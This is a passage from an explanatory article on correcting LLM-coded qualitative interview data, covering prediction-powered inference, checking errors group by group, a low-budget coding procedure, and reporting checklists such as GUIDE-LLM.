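This subtraction is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, which combines a model's predictions for the whole dataset with a smaller set of expert codes. Design-based supervised learning makes the correction interview by interview. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) gives the formula, which in simplified form is:

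corrected value = model's code + (R / π) × (expert's code − model's code)

R is 1 if an expert checked the interview and 0 if not, and π is the interview's chance of being checked. In this example π is 200/10,000, or 0.02, so each checked interview stands for 50. A false positive that the experts catch gets the value 1 + 50 × (0 − 1) = −49. This value is meaningless for a single interview, but the average of all 10,000 corrected values is 20%. Researchers can also use the corrected values in a regression, for example to compare hosts and refugees of similar income.

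Interviews do not all need the same chance of being selected for checking. A team could check a larger share of the interviews from a small minority, provided it knows each interview's chance of selection and none is zero. *Large Language Model Hacking* sets out the same condition. Checking only the passages on which models disagree would break it, because passages on which they agree would have no chance of selection, so mistakes the models share would never be checked.

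### Why each group needs its own check

As in the earlier example, the model's reported rate for refugees, 20%, happens to be correct. If the researchers combined the groups and subtracted the average error of 4 points from both rates, the false difference would remain.

| | Refugees | Hosts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's rate | 20% | 28% | 8 points |
| Corrected by the average error of both groups | 16% | 24% | 8 points |
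| Corrected by each group's own error | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

Recoding 200 interviews from each group would give the corrected difference a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the study could easily miss a real difference smaller than about 7 points. Design-based supervised learning can handle both groups in one analysis because it corrects individual interviews, but it still needs enough recoded interviews from each group.

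The corrected estimate is also barely more precise than one made without the model. If the experts had ignored the model and reported the rate in their 200 host interviews, the standard error would still have been about 2.8 points.

If a more accurate model still found 80% of the worried hosts but wrongly applied the code to only 3% of the others, the standard error would fall to about 1.8 points. Experts working alone would have to code about 500 interviews to match that. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) points out that no general formula predicts when a correction will beat collecting more expert codes. But after a first round of recoding, a team can calculate both standard errors and use them to decide where to spend its remaining money.

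Very small expert-coded samples can work, but less reliably. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports that with 25 expert-coded cases, more than 86% of the corrected intervals contained the true value in each of 17 tasks, compared with the usual target of 95%.

The correction assumes that the experts are applying meaningful codes. If the codebook puts both a husband's ban and a mother-in-law's support under "lack of autonomy", the experts will follow it, and the corrected rate will accurately measure how often a misleading code applies. The correction cannot restore a meaning that the codebook leaves out or give interviewees authority over it. The experts' mistakes also carry over into the result, a problem that *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses.

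### A procedure for a team with little money

For a few dozen interviews, the cheapest choice may be to do without a model. Zhu and colleagues' human coders spent an average of 12 hours each coding 21 interviews of about an hour. Leaving out the model also respects the case for refusing AI in reflexive work. For several hundred interviews, a team with two local coders could do the following:

1. Read about 20 varied interviews in the original language. Write the codebook from them, keep important expressions in the speakers' own words and explain each one for outsiders.
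2. Code ten more interviews by hand and use them to improve the prompt. Try the model on both the originals and the translations, then check the chosen version on a few interviews that played no part in improving it.
3. Have the model code every interview separately and give an exact quotation and interview number for each code. Search for the quotations with a script, and read the surrounding passage for any that will appear in the report.
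4. Ask for exceptions to each theme, and read some of the interviews in which the model found none.
5. Recode a random sample from each group before reporting any percentages. If there is no money for this, leave out numerical comparisons between groups.
6. Discuss the draft with some of the interviewees and change it where they show that it is wrong. In Zimbabwe, this would mean meeting the young mothers separately from their mothers-in-law.

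Only the last step gives the interviewees any authority, so a team should budget for it before paying for a second model.

### What journals, funders and guidelines ask for

Many journals now require authors to declare their use of AI, but Kempny and colleagues note that these declarations are generic and not designed for qualitative research. Of the 75 studies they reviewed, 13% gave no details of their prompts. Funders do not seem to have common rules for this kind of analysis.

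In July 2026, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published more specific guidance, a checklist called GUIDE-LLM, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. It has 14 items, including the exact model version, the exact prompts, the handling of sensitive data and how people validated the output. A panel of 80 experts voted on the items, and each needed more than two-thirds support to be included. Checking for bias that could affect a study's conclusions, including cultural bias, did not reach that threshold and is only an optional item in the online version.

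A checklist specifically for qualitative research is still in development. *COREQ+LLM* describes plans to extend COREQ, a widely used checklist from 2007, with the help of 141 experts. The planned topics include validation, bias mitigation and the qualifications of the people operating the model.

A team could meet all 14 GUIDE-LLM requirements and still publish the false difference between refugees and hosts, because the checklist requires human validation but not error rates by group. Authors can report those rates anyway, and can also state which language the model read, who translated the interviews, who wrote the codebook and whether any interviewees saw the interpretation before publication.
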